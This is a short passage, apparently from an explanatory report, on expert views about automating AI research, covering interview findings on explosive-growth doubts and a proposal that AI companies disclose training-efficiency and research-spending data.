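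The university researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models and know which tasks they have stopped doing themselves. They may also generalise from writing code, the part of research that AI speeds up most. Twenty of the 25 interviewees nevertheless named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

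Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the figures that would narrow these disagreements: how efficiently they trained each new model, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produced. With several years of such data, outsiders could see whether each index point added more to research than the last, and whether the extra research still produced better models once the easily checked improvements had run out.
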